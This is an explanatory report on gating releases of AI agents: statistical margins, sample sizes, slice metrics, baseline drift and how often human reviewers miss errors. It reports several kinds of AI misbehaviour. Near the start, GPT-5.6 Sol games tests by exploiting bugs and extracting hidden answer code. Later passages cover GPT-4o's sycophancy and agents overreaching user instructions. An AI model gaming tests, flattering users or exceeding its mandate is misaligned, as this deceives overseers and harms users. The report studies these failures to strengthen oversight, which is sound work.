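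A capability test in June shows how much a result can depend on one scoring choice. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using prohibited methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

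| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, partly because its test has too few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

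With a 24-hour threshold, the release decision would have depended on how cheating was scored, so the team must set both the scoring rule and the threshold before the test. The cautious scoring rule depends on what the threshold is for. If it is a minimum for useful work, cheating should count as failure. If it is a limit on dangerous capabilities, counting cheating as failure could make the agent look less capable than it is. In both cases, the team should also report the cheating rate separately and could make cheating a hard metric when the agent breaks an explicit rule.

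### Which metrics can bear an automatic block

A single violation, such as an unauthorised payment, a changed booking or a call to a forbidden tool, can justify blocking a release if code can confirm it from records. The reason for the block is that the violation happened, so the test doesn't have to be large enough to estimate how often it will happen again. The team still has to test the code on harmless cases, because a bug in the check would block every release that triggers it.

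A validated judge can support a block when failures are common and the threshold applies to the overall rate. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of good answers, a flawless version has well under a 1% chance of receiving 20 or more flags in 200 cases, so a team could reasonably block at 20 flags. That threshold would stop a version that had become much worse, but it would not detect a harm that occurs once in 500 cases.

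Rare, serious harms that only a judge can detect are the hardest to handle. Bousetouane's rule, that a judge's finding alone should never block a release, is safer here than AGO's, because 100 labelled cases are too few to show that the judge's false-flag rate is low enough. The breach can still be treated as a hard failure if the gate holds the release while a person reads each flagged case and decides only whether the violation occurred. If it did, the release stays blocked and the reviewer can't approve it. At a 5% false-flag rate, the reviewer would read about ten harmless cases in a test of 200.

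This procedure removes false alarms but can't catch violations the judge missed. For a harm such as a fabricated medical fact, a person should therefore also read a random sample of the answers the judge passed.

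## How far a new version may fall below the old one

The refund team's corrected version made no unauthorised refunds in its test, but its answer quality is still two points below the old version's. That drop exceeds the team's one-point margin but would be within the three-point default in Zeloni and colleagues' AGO gate. The right margin depends on how large a drop in quality the company can accept, and the test has to be large enough to detect a drop of that size.

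### Why a gate needs both a floor and a baseline

A fixed minimum score doesn't catch a drop that stays above it, as Maiorano's 80% threshold showed. In *91% pass rate. Gate green. Shipped. Worst regression we had all quarter*, Walker describes a system that had scored 96% to 97% for weeks on a test of how well it classified what users wanted. A change then cut the score to 91%, but the gate required only 90%, so the team shipped it. Comparing the new score with the baseline would have flagged the drop of at least five points.

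A baseline also helps when the test changes. Maiorano's assistant scored lower after the team added harder questions, which in effect made the fixed 80% threshold stricter. Running both versions on the new questions keeps the comparison fair.

To compare the two versions, the team has to rerun the old one, because its recorded score can go out of date. Bhardwaj imagines an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a supplier updates the underlying model without notice. A team that still used 93% as its baseline would blame the next version for a drop that had already happened.

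However, a comparison with the old version can't show whether the old version was good enough. If the refund team had released the version that made six unauthorised refunds, a later version that also made six would show no regression. The comparison is also impossible for a new agent, which has no baseline.

A release gate needs both a fixed limit and a limit relative to the old version. Liang (2026) proposes such a gate in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*. It allows no critical safety failures, even if the old version had some, and requires that no critical workflow falls below its baseline.

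### Choosing the margin

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a drug that may be slightly less effective than the standard one but is cheaper or easier to take. They run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new treatment is worse by no more than a stated margin. In terms of pass rates, with a margin of δ, the trial has to show that

p_new > p_old − δ.

The trial starts from the assumption that the new treatment is unacceptably worse, and the researchers need evidence to reject that assumption. A small trial with an unclear result therefore counts against the new treatment.

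*Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* defines the margin as the largest loss of efficacy that is clinically acceptable. It also describes how the US drug regulator, the FDA, recommends setting it. Researchers take the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the standard drug's benefit over a placebo as a cautious estimate of that benefit. They then choose a margin that preserves a meaningful share of it, typically at least half.

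A release team can set its margin in a similar way. Suppose the refund agent replaced a set of standard replies that passed for quality in 70% of 200 test cases. The agent's 88% is an 18-point improvement, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 26 points. If a new version must preserve half of the 10-point lower bound, it may fall about five points below the current agent.

That calculation leaves out what customers would notice. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, researchers should also work out the smallest difference that matters clinically and use the narrower of the two margins. If the refund team thinks a drop of more than three points would bring complaints, its margin should be three points, not five.

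The same article warns that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials. Release teams have the same temptation, because narrow margins need many test cases.

### What 200 cases can show

The refund agent's quality fell from 176 good answers in 200 to 172. If each version had its own random sample of 200 cases, the standard error of the difference would be

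√(0.88 × 0.12/200 + 0.86 × 0.14/200) ≈ 3.4 percentage points.

The 95% interval for the true change extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.6 points, either side of the measured 2-point drop, so it runs from a drop of 8.6 points to a gain of 4.6. If the team had no reason beforehand to expect one result over another, the chance that the true drop exceeds three points is about 38%.

To show non-inferiority, the team would need many more cases. If both versions have the same true pass rate p, the number of cases for each version is

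n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ².

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a version that is exactly δ worse to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an equally good version an 80% chance of passing. With p at 88% and a three-point margin, n is about 1,450. At Bhardwaj's price of $5 to $15 for a complex run, testing one version would cost $7,250 to $21,750.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. A five-point margin requires about 520 cases per version and a one-point margin about 13,000, so the refund team's original one-point margin was far narrower than its test could support. More cases are also needed if the new version is actually slightly worse. With a three-point margin and a true drop of one point, the team would need about 3,400 cases per version for the same 80% chance of passing.

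### Testing both versions on the same cases

Some cases are harder than others, and two versions of an agent tend to fail the same ones. If both versions attempt the same cases, differences in difficulty mostly cancel out in the comparison. If the correlation between the two versions' results is r, the comparison needs only about (1 − r) times as many cases. A correlation of 0.5 would cut the refund team's 1,450 cases per version to about 725 cases that both versions attempt.

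Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, studied 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that treating the two models' results as independent required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as comparing them question by question. The advantage of comparing question by question may be smaller for agents whose behaviour varies a lot between attempts. The team can check for this variation by running the old version twice on the same cases, since any result that changes between the runs changed by chance.

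This correction is easy to misapply. Kotawala gives an example with pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, which requires 1,028 cases. Two popular statistical tools and a standard textbook formula give 736, and a user who multiplies that by 1 − r gets 515, about half as many as needed. The result is too low because the tools' figure, though not wrong, leaves out the second version's variance.

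Pairing the results by task can narrow the interval enough to change the verdict. Patodiya (2026), in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, compared a small code model with a larger, more heavily compressed one on the same 542 tasks. The small model solved 366, including 48 that the larger one didn't, and the larger one solved 363, including 45 that the small one didn't. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 2.4 points worse to 3.5 points better for the small model, so it met a three-point margin. If Patodiya had treated the two sets of results as independent, the interval would have started at 4.1 points worse and the small model would have failed.

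Patodiya chose that margin after seeing the data and acknowledges this in the paper. A release team should choose its margin before seeing the data, because afterwards it could almost always find one that its version meets.

The uncertainty in the refund agent's two-point drop depends on how many cases changed result. If ten answers newly fail and six newly pass, testing both versions on the same cases reduces the uncertainty from 6.6 points to about 3.9. If 24 newly fail and 20 newly pass, the uncertainty falls only to about 6.5 points.

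### When the judge hides a drop

Errors by an LLM judge can make a worse version look almost as good as the old one. If the judge flags a share t of bad answers and wrongly flags a share f of good ones, the measured drop will on average be only t − f times the true drop, and testing more cases won't correct this. For example, a judge that catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones would turn a four-point drop into 2.8 points, which is within a three-point margin.

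Medical trials have a similar weakness. If 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the two groups become more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that this can raise the chance of accepting an inferior treatment from 2.5% to as much as 10%.

If t and f are the same for both versions, the team can correct the observed drop by dividing it by t − f. But a new version may write in a different style, which could change how often the judge makes mistakes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes a test for this. The test groups outputs that share the same task and correct label, shuffles the agents' names within each group, and checks whether the judge's acceptance rates differ between agents by more than chance would explain. A release team could run the same test on a sample that people have labelled.

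### How AGO decides that a version is worse

AGO's statistical gate calculates the probability that the new version's true pass rate is more than δ below the old one's:

ρ = P(p_new < p_old − δ, given the data).

To do this, AGO uses the test results to model each version's pass rate as a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. For k passes in n cases, the distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). AGO draws many random pairs of pass rates, one from each version's distribution, and counts how often the new version's rate is more than δ below the old one's. It does this separately for each category of cases and then combines the categories by weight.

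For the refund agent's quality alone, with one category and a three-point margin, the curves are Beta(177, 25) for the old version and Beta(173, 29) for the new one, which gives a ρ of about 38%. AGO's default profile starts review at 50% and its stricter profile at 40%, so either profile would allow the release on this metric.

A non-inferiority test would not, because it needs that probability to be below about 5%. Some gates do the opposite and stop a version only on strong evidence that it is worse. The old version gave 176 good answers, and the table shows how many a new version would need under each rule.

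| Rule, with a three-point margin | Good answers needed out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Release only if the test shows that the drop is within the margin | 181 |
| AGO's stricter profile | 172 |
| AGO's default profile | 170 |
| Release unless the test shows that the drop exceeds the margin | 158 |

With only 200 cases, the choice of rule matters more than changing the margin by a point or two. The strictest rule would reject most versions that are exactly as good as the old one, while the most lenient would release a version that scored nine points lower in the test.

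In the simulation of five-point drops described earlier, Zeloni and colleagues also tested a simple rule of releasing any version whose observed drop is three points or less.

| Cases per version | Worse versions released, simple rule | Worse versions released, stricter AGO | Unchanged versions held back, simple rule | Unchanged versions held back, stricter AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 40.3% | 48.6% |
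| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 39.3% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 23.4% | 30.0% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 17.9% | 23.8% |

At 200 cases, the stricter profile releases about seven fewer of every 100 versions that have become five points worse, and holds back about six more of every 100 unchanged ones. This is worthwhile if a bad release is much worse than an extra review, but the gate still releases more than one in five of the worse versions.

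AGO's default profile did no better than the simple rule. Depending on the number of cases, it released between 29.8% and 43.9% of the worse versions, compared with 29.3% to 41.8% for the simple rule. This is to be expected because the probability that the true drop exceeds three points reaches 50% when the observed drop is about three points, so the default profile starts review at almost the same score at which the simple rule stops releasing. The default profile mainly adds a separate blocking level, at an observed drop of about six points in 200 cases.

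In a test of 200 cases, the stricter profile triggers review at an observed drop of about two points, so a simple rule with a two-point margin would perform much like it. AGO's advantage is that this threshold changes with the size of the test. In a test of 20 cases, any drop would lead to review.

The simulation used only 121 random draws to estimate each probability. The refund agent's estimated risk of 38% would therefore have a standard error of more than four points, so chance alone could push it above the 40% limit. Extra draws take almost no computing time, so a team that copies this method should use thousands.

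AGO also treats the two versions' results as independent even when both attempt the same cases. Zeloni and colleagues call this cautious because it makes the gate more likely to choose review or block. That is true when the observed drop is smaller than the margin, but when the drop is larger, the assumption makes the gate more lenient. For example, if the observed drop is five points and the standard error is 3.4 points, ρ is about 72% and the version goes to review. If accounting for the shared cases cut the standard error to two points, ρ would be about 84% and AGO would block the version. Zeloni and colleagues plan to add a paired comparison.

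### What an overall score hides

An average over cases can hide a failure for the same reason an average over metrics can. When one group of cases gets worse, its effect on the overall score is the size of its drop multiplied by its share of the cases. If scores on 4% of the cases drop by 24 points, the overall score falls by only about one point.

Walker blames the fall to 91% on one such slice, ambiguous refund requests, where the score dropped from 98% to 74%. But those requests made up 4% of traffic, so their drop would explain only one of the five or six points lost. Either they made up a much larger share of the test, or something else got worse too.

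*Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) provides better evidence from a June experiment on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The researchers wrote 238 test cases, most of which check one part of the software around the language model, and grouped them into slices by part. The tests don't call the model, so they give the same result every time, and the working agent passes all of them. The researchers then disabled seven parts, one at a time.

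| Part disabled | Fall in overall score (points) | Fall in that part's slice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting requests outside the agent's scope | 1.7 | 36.4 |
| Detecting what the customer intends | 4.2 | 25.0 |
| Deciding when to escalate | 4.6 | 50.0 |
| Scanning for input to block | 5.0 | 63.2 |
| Rewriting requests in standard terms | 5.9 | 80.0 |
| Splitting a request into steps | 5.9 | 90.9 |
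| Matching requests to known items | 26.5 | 95.2 |

The last fault had wide effects because many other parts depend on matching. The other six changed the overall score by less than six points. In five of the seven experiments, the score on the disabled part's slice fell the most, so an engineer would have known where to look.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't surprising for a slice to fail when someone disables the part it tests. They put more weight on how little the overall score and most other slices moved, and they argue that people could mistake such small changes in the overall score for noise. That wouldn't apply to their own tests, which have no noise, and a three-point margin on the overall score would have caught six of the seven faults. In the refund team's test, however, chance can move the difference by 6.6 points either way, so the six smallest falls could all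 pass for noise.

Zhang and colleagues chose the faults themselves. They also recreated two real faults from the agent's history, but neither changed the score of any slice because no test covered the behaviour. In another incident, a change meant to stop the agent placing unconfirmed orders also stopped it placing many confirmed ones. The slice that should have tested this had no cases, and only human review caught the problem.

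Four of the 23 slices had no cases, and the gate reports them as "uncovered" instead of 100%. The tests also compare the agent with its own past behaviour, so if that behaviour was wrong, the gate will count the mistake as correct.

### What margins for slices cost

A large drop on a small slice may barely change the overall score, so a team can give each slice its own margin. Walker's team now blocks a version if the score on any slice drops by more than three points or the overall score drops by more than 1.5 points.

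That rule produces many false alarms when slices are small. Suppose the refund team divides its 200 cases into ten slices of 20. Each case is then worth five points, so one extra failure breaches a three-point margin. If the two versions' results are independent, a new version exactly as good as the old one has about a 40% chance of breaching the margin in any one slice, and more than a 99% chance of breaching it in at least one of the ten.

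To keep the total false-alarm rate below 5%, the team would have to widen each slice's margin to 25 points. A fall from 98% to 74%, like the one Walker describes, would then pass. Walker does recommend checking whether each slice's scores over the last five good runs vary by more than the margin.

Liang's gate forbids only a "statistically significant regression in protected slices". This avoids most false alarms, but it gives small slices very little protection. In a slice of 20 cases that starts at 88%, the score would have to fall by about 20 points before the drop became significant. A team could also make a breach less likely by testing fewer cases in the slice.

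Requiring proof that every slice is within its margin avoids that loophole but requires much more data. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, calculate how much more for Spotify, which tests changes by giving them to some users and not others. Spotify recommends a release only if every "guardrail" metric passes a non-inferiority test.

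Adding guardrails doesn't increase the risk of releasing a version that breaches one of them, because that version must still pass the test for the guardrail it breaches. Each test can therefore keep its 5% error rate. But a good version has to pass every test, and if five independent tests each pass a good version 80% of the time, it will pass all five only 33% of the time. To guarantee at least 80% overall, each test needs to pass good versions 96% of the time. For the refund agent's three-point margin, this raises the number of cases needed per version from 1,450 to about 2,700 for each slice.

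Few teams can manage several hundred cases for each of ten slices. The refund team could choose the two or three where a fall would do the most harm, such as customers just outside the refund period, and test only those with that many cases. A breach in any other slice could go to a reviewer, who can read 20 answers in a few minutes. Small slices are much less of a problem where code can check the behaviour without calling a model, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, because any new failure is real.

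### How small drops add up

If every approved version becomes the new baseline, ten drops of three points could take the refund agent's quality score from 88% to 58% without breaching the limit on how far one version may fall below the last. A minimum score of 80% would block the third of these versions, but the agent would already have lost six points.

In medical research, "bio-creep" occurs when a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial, so that treatments get worse over time (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*). The risk is even greater for software, because companies can update it far more often than they can replace a drug.

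Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the approval of updates to software that diagnoses patients. They measured the software's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update could be approved only if it was no more than five points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

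In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. After two updates, both measures were 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved steadily for a while and then alternated between worse and better. The table shows the sensitivity of the final approved version.

| What each update had to match | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then fluctuate |
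|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the last approved version let sensitivity fall by about seven points in the first simulation. Comparing each update with the original version prevented that, but it did badly in the second simulation, because once the software had become much better than the original, an update could lose most of that improvement and still pass. Comparing each update with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

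That protection slows down good updates. In another simulation, where every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity over the whole period averaged 75.3% under the strict policy and 77.1% when updates only had to match the last approved version. Feng and colleagues say the two policies they designed to control errors can't do so indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest that experts might do a full review every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

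### Keeping the baseline from sliding

A release team can get much of this protection by setting two limits, such as a maximum drop of three points from the last approved version and five points from a fixed reference version. In the example of successive three-point drops, the first would pass, but the second would bring the total drop to six points and exceed the five-point limit.

The reference should rise when the agent improves, or it will become as easy to beat as the original version was in Feng and colleagues' second simulation. One of their policies changes the reference only when a new version has proved better than the current one. A refund team could do the same and never lower the reference automatically.

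The team should rerun the reference version alongside the new one rather than use the highest score ever recorded, which probably includes some luck. If ten equally good versions each pass 88% of the time, the best of their ten scores on 200 cases will be about 3.5 points too high on average. A gate that allowed a three-point drop from that score would stop an unchanged version more than half the time.

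Rerunning the old version also helps when customers' requests change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier error controls hold only if the data distribution stays the same. The old version's score on last year's requests may not be a fair comparison for a new version tested on this year's.

A person should also approve every reduction in the baseline, intentional or not, after seeing both the latest drop and the total loss since the reference version. Walker warns that if the baseline updates after every run, a drop of half a point a day will pass every time. Walker's team updates it only after a passing run and requires a person to approve any intentional drop. But a run with an unintended half-point drop would still pass, so it could lower the baseline without anyone's approval.

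Checking the total limit takes a larger test than the team can run for every release. The refund team could check each weekly version on 200 cases and, every three months, compare the current version with the reference on 1,500 cases. A slow decline might then go unnoticed for up to three months rather than for years.

### Why hard metrics usually get no margin

The first draft of the new refund agent made six unauthorised refunds in 200 cases, so it scored 97% on that metric, down from the old version's 100%. A margin of three percentage points would have allowed that drop. At 10,000 refunds a day, the company would have been accepting about 300 unauthorised refunds a day.

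A margin makes sense for answer quality, where a small loss may be worth accepting for 22 more completed tasks. The team made unauthorised refunds a hard metric because it refuses to trade them for gains elsewhere, and a margin would allow that trade. If the team can accept a few failures, it should set the floor to allow for them, at 99% for example, because adding a margin as well would allow for them twice.

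Comparing a new version with the baseline is still useful for catching declines that the floor allows. With a floor of 99%, a version that makes two unauthorised refunds in 200 cases passes, even if the old version made none. The team could send that version to a reviewer, who can read both cases and find out what changed.

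## Whether reviewers catch what they are sent

A reviewer who is sent two unauthorised refunds will probably see what went wrong. A version with 40 failed checks and long transcripts is harder to judge, and soft metrics are only worth having if reviewers usually judge such versions correctly. The earlier cost example assumed that reviewers miss 20% of bad versions, which made review the cheapest choice when the chance of a bad version was between 0.6% and 6.8%. If they miss 60%, that range shrinks to between about 1.3% (5,000/400,000) and 2.4% (15,000/620,000).

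A high miss rate can therefore be a reason to make a soft metric hard. In that example, a breach of a noisy metric raised the chance of a bad version to 2.9%, which justified a review if reviewers missed 20% of bad versions. If they miss 60%, the team should block the release instead, because a review would cost $22,400, including the harm from bad versions that get through, while blocking would cost $19,400. A team that still assumed a 20% miss rate would expect the review to cost $10,800.

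### How often people miss an agent's errors

Recent experiments have measured how well people check an agent's single actions or answers, not releases. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 40% of these overreaching actions.

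Some of those approvals were not clearly mistakes. Most people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many users might well have welcomed. Excluding that action, the figure is 32%.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of which violated an explicit instruction. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent copied the raw invoice rows into it. The experiment varied how much information each group of volunteers saw. The last column of the table applies each group's error rates to the cost example.

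| What reviewers saw | Violations approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time | Review would be cheapest between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds | 1.5% and 2.3% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds | 1.2% and 2.9% |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds | 1.1% and 3.6% |
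| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds | 1.0% and 4.7% |

The extra information made a large difference, but the benefit of rearranging it is less certain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. With either display, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

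Half of the requests in this experiment were violations. A reviewer who sees one bad version in 100 has less reason to look hard, so her miss rate could be higher.

A better display can also make people more confident without making them better at finding errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to check a web-browsing agent's answers. They compared the agent's ordinary log with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the evidence. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display. But judging from the published averages, participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and accuracy rose only because they rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one. Their average confidence in the wrong answers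 they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

In another of the team's studies, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A release reviewer could make the same mistake with a transcript in which the refund agent looks up the policy, quotes it and then misapplies it.

These miss rates don't carry over directly to releases. A release reviewer may have hours instead of seconds, and she usually has several chances to notice a bad version. If it makes three unauthorised refunds and she has an independent 40% chance of missing each one, she has only about a 6% chance of missing all three. But if she has misunderstood the refund policy, she could miss them all. A slight fall in answer quality is even harder to catch, because it may not show in any single answer.

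### What happens when reviewers get more work

A team that adds soft metrics also adds reviews, and reviewers may respond by reading less. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 code changes proposed by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

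| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful work and approved the rest more quickly. Some approvals without a comment may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so the figures don't prove that reviewers stopped checking.

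The lost reviews did no visible damage, and the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat. Perhaps those reviews would have caught little, or the automated reviewers made up for them. But He and colleagues warn that the reversal rate doesn't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

A queue of agent releases could grow in the same way, although agent releases are usually larger than code changes. In the AGO simulation, the stricter setting sent 21% of unchanged versions to review. At that rate, a company with 40 agents and weekly releases would have about eight reviews a week even if no agent ever got worse. Suppose its reviewers miss 20% of bad versions when they read carefully, but have time to read only half of what they receive and approve the rest unread. They would then miss 60% of bad versions overall. The unread versions would still wait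 in the queue, so most of the delay would remain even though nobody checked them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, responding to a US government consultation, both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. People get used to confirmation requests and start approving them without scrutiny. This is the companies' judgement rather than a measured result.

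Effort also affects whether reviewers correct mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work. In many release processes, approving a version takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a justification and arguing with the developers. The team could make approval and rejection equally demanding by requiring a written reason for either decision.

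### What happened to flagged launches at Airbnb

Airbnb provides evidence about actual release decisions, though for ordinary software and not for agents. The company tests changes on a share of its users, and a system called Experiment Guardrails flags experiments that may harm another team's metrics. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), which relays an account by Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara, reports about 25 flagged experiments a month. Affected teams and other stakeholders review each one and eventually stop about five of them.

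Airbnb's guardrails are soft metrics. If they were hard metrics, they would have stopped all 25 changes, including the 20 that people accepted after review. The reviews are more than a formality, because one in five ends with a stopped launch.

However, we can't tell from these figures how often the reviewers were right. They would stop five of the 25 changes if only five were harmful and they caught them all, or if half were harmful and they missed 60% of those. Spotify credits automated, required guardrails for the 42% rollback rate in its experiments, but a rollback rate also counts only the problems someone caught. To estimate its reviewers' miss rate, a release team has to track the versions they approved and record how many later caused problems.

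### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. ChatGPT was a chat assistant, not an agent, but the case is relevant because managers had both test scores and reviewers' opinions when they decided to release the update.

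OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. Its tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Expert testers also talk to each new model before launch, and some reported that this one felt "slightly off". They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

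Despite these impressions, OpenAI released the update because the trial users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites the missing sycophancy tests and the testers' doubts as signs that OpenAI released the update prematurely.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. Until then, its blocking tests had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and it had used tests for issues such as hallucination and deception more to track progress. It also committed to stopping a launch on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even if trials with users looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional trial stage for some updates.

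The case shows that people can notice a problem before launch that no metric covers, but not how often they are right. OpenAI's account gives no figure for how many good updates also felt slightly off to someone, and if half of them did, the warning carried little information. Published cases are also a biased sample, because a company has no reason to publish a post-mortem about an update that testers doubted and everyone then liked. A team can get better evidence by recording each reviewer's doubts before every launch and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

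Soft metrics alone wouldn't have helped, because no metric flagged the sycophancy. A gate that sends only failed scores to reviewers would have released the update without human review. OpenAI's testers saw the problem because they try every new model. A release team should likewise have someone use each major new version, including those that pass every test.

The testers also needed the authority to delay the launch. A rule could let any reviewer hold a version for a fixed time while the team designs a test for the reviewer's concern. This would be better than giving each reviewer a permanent veto, which would let anyone with a vague feeling stop a sound release. OpenAI's staff, for example, could have given the old and new versions the same bad business plan and compared how warmly each praised it. In the cost example, a two-day hold costs $4,000 in delay. Leaving aside the cost of the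 test, the hold is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.4% chance of stopping a version that would do $1,000,000 of harm.

### What makes a review better

There is only weak evidence that sending reviewers fewer versions, an obvious remedy, works by itself. Microsoft argued in the same US consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. In Yan's experiment, some participants had a model deal with eight of the 18 actions, which left them ten to decide, including all seven that the user hadn't asked for. They approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% for people who reviewed all 18, so the experiment gives no sign that a shorter queue makes people look harder. But it couldn't detect fatigue that builds up over weeks, because each group spent less than two and a half minutes on its decisions.

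Yan's remaining participants could set rules in advance to allow a type of action, forbid it or ask each time. They chose to be asked in 81% of their rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This comparison was exploratory, and their rules determined which actions they saw. Still, a team that makes every metric soft may likewise be putting off hard decisions until a busy reviewer has to make them.

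Choosing the right cases for review probably matters more than sending fewer. Airbnb's guardrails flag most metrics only when they fall by more than a set percentage, but can flag any statistically significant drop in an especially sensitive one, such as revenue. Its engineers can also test an alert's threshold on past data before using it. In an example from Airbnb's *It Wasn’t a Culture Problem*, a new threshold silenced an alert that had been going off once a day. A release team could apply its thresholds to past versions to see how many reviews they would have caused. It should include versions it knows were bad, to check that the thresholds would have sent them to review.

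The order of cases within a review matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people meant to oversee an AI test-grading system tended to regrade the tests themselves. Participants suggested concentrating on the most important cases, such as those where a grading error would make a student fail, and on unusual answers that the system was more likely to get wrong. These were suggestions, not measured improvements, but they fit the refund agent well, because its reviewer could start with refunds just outside the permitted period and leave the routine ones until last.

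Reviewers need transcripts as well as scores. Hossain and colleagues' results support showing the original instruction, the exact action and the steps behind it on one screen, with links to the records. For a disputed refund, the screen would show the relevant policy clause, the payment and the messages that led to it.

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely too much on an AI system, but they reduce this overreliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the system's recommendation also reduces it. According to the same research, people miss problems that an automated tool didn't flag. These findings support the earlier advice to hide the judge's scores from reviewers at first and to include some passed answers in the review.

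A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, found that two human experts' criticisms of the same paper overlapped only 3.4% of the time. Reviewing a paper is more open-ended than deciding whether a refund was authorised, but the result suggests that one reviewer finding no problem is weak evidence that there is none. Maiorano had two people and an LLM judge assess the same 60 test results from the marketing assistant. The judge's agreement with the human reviewer depended heavily on which person it was compared with (kappa was 0.44 for one and only 0.15 for the other).

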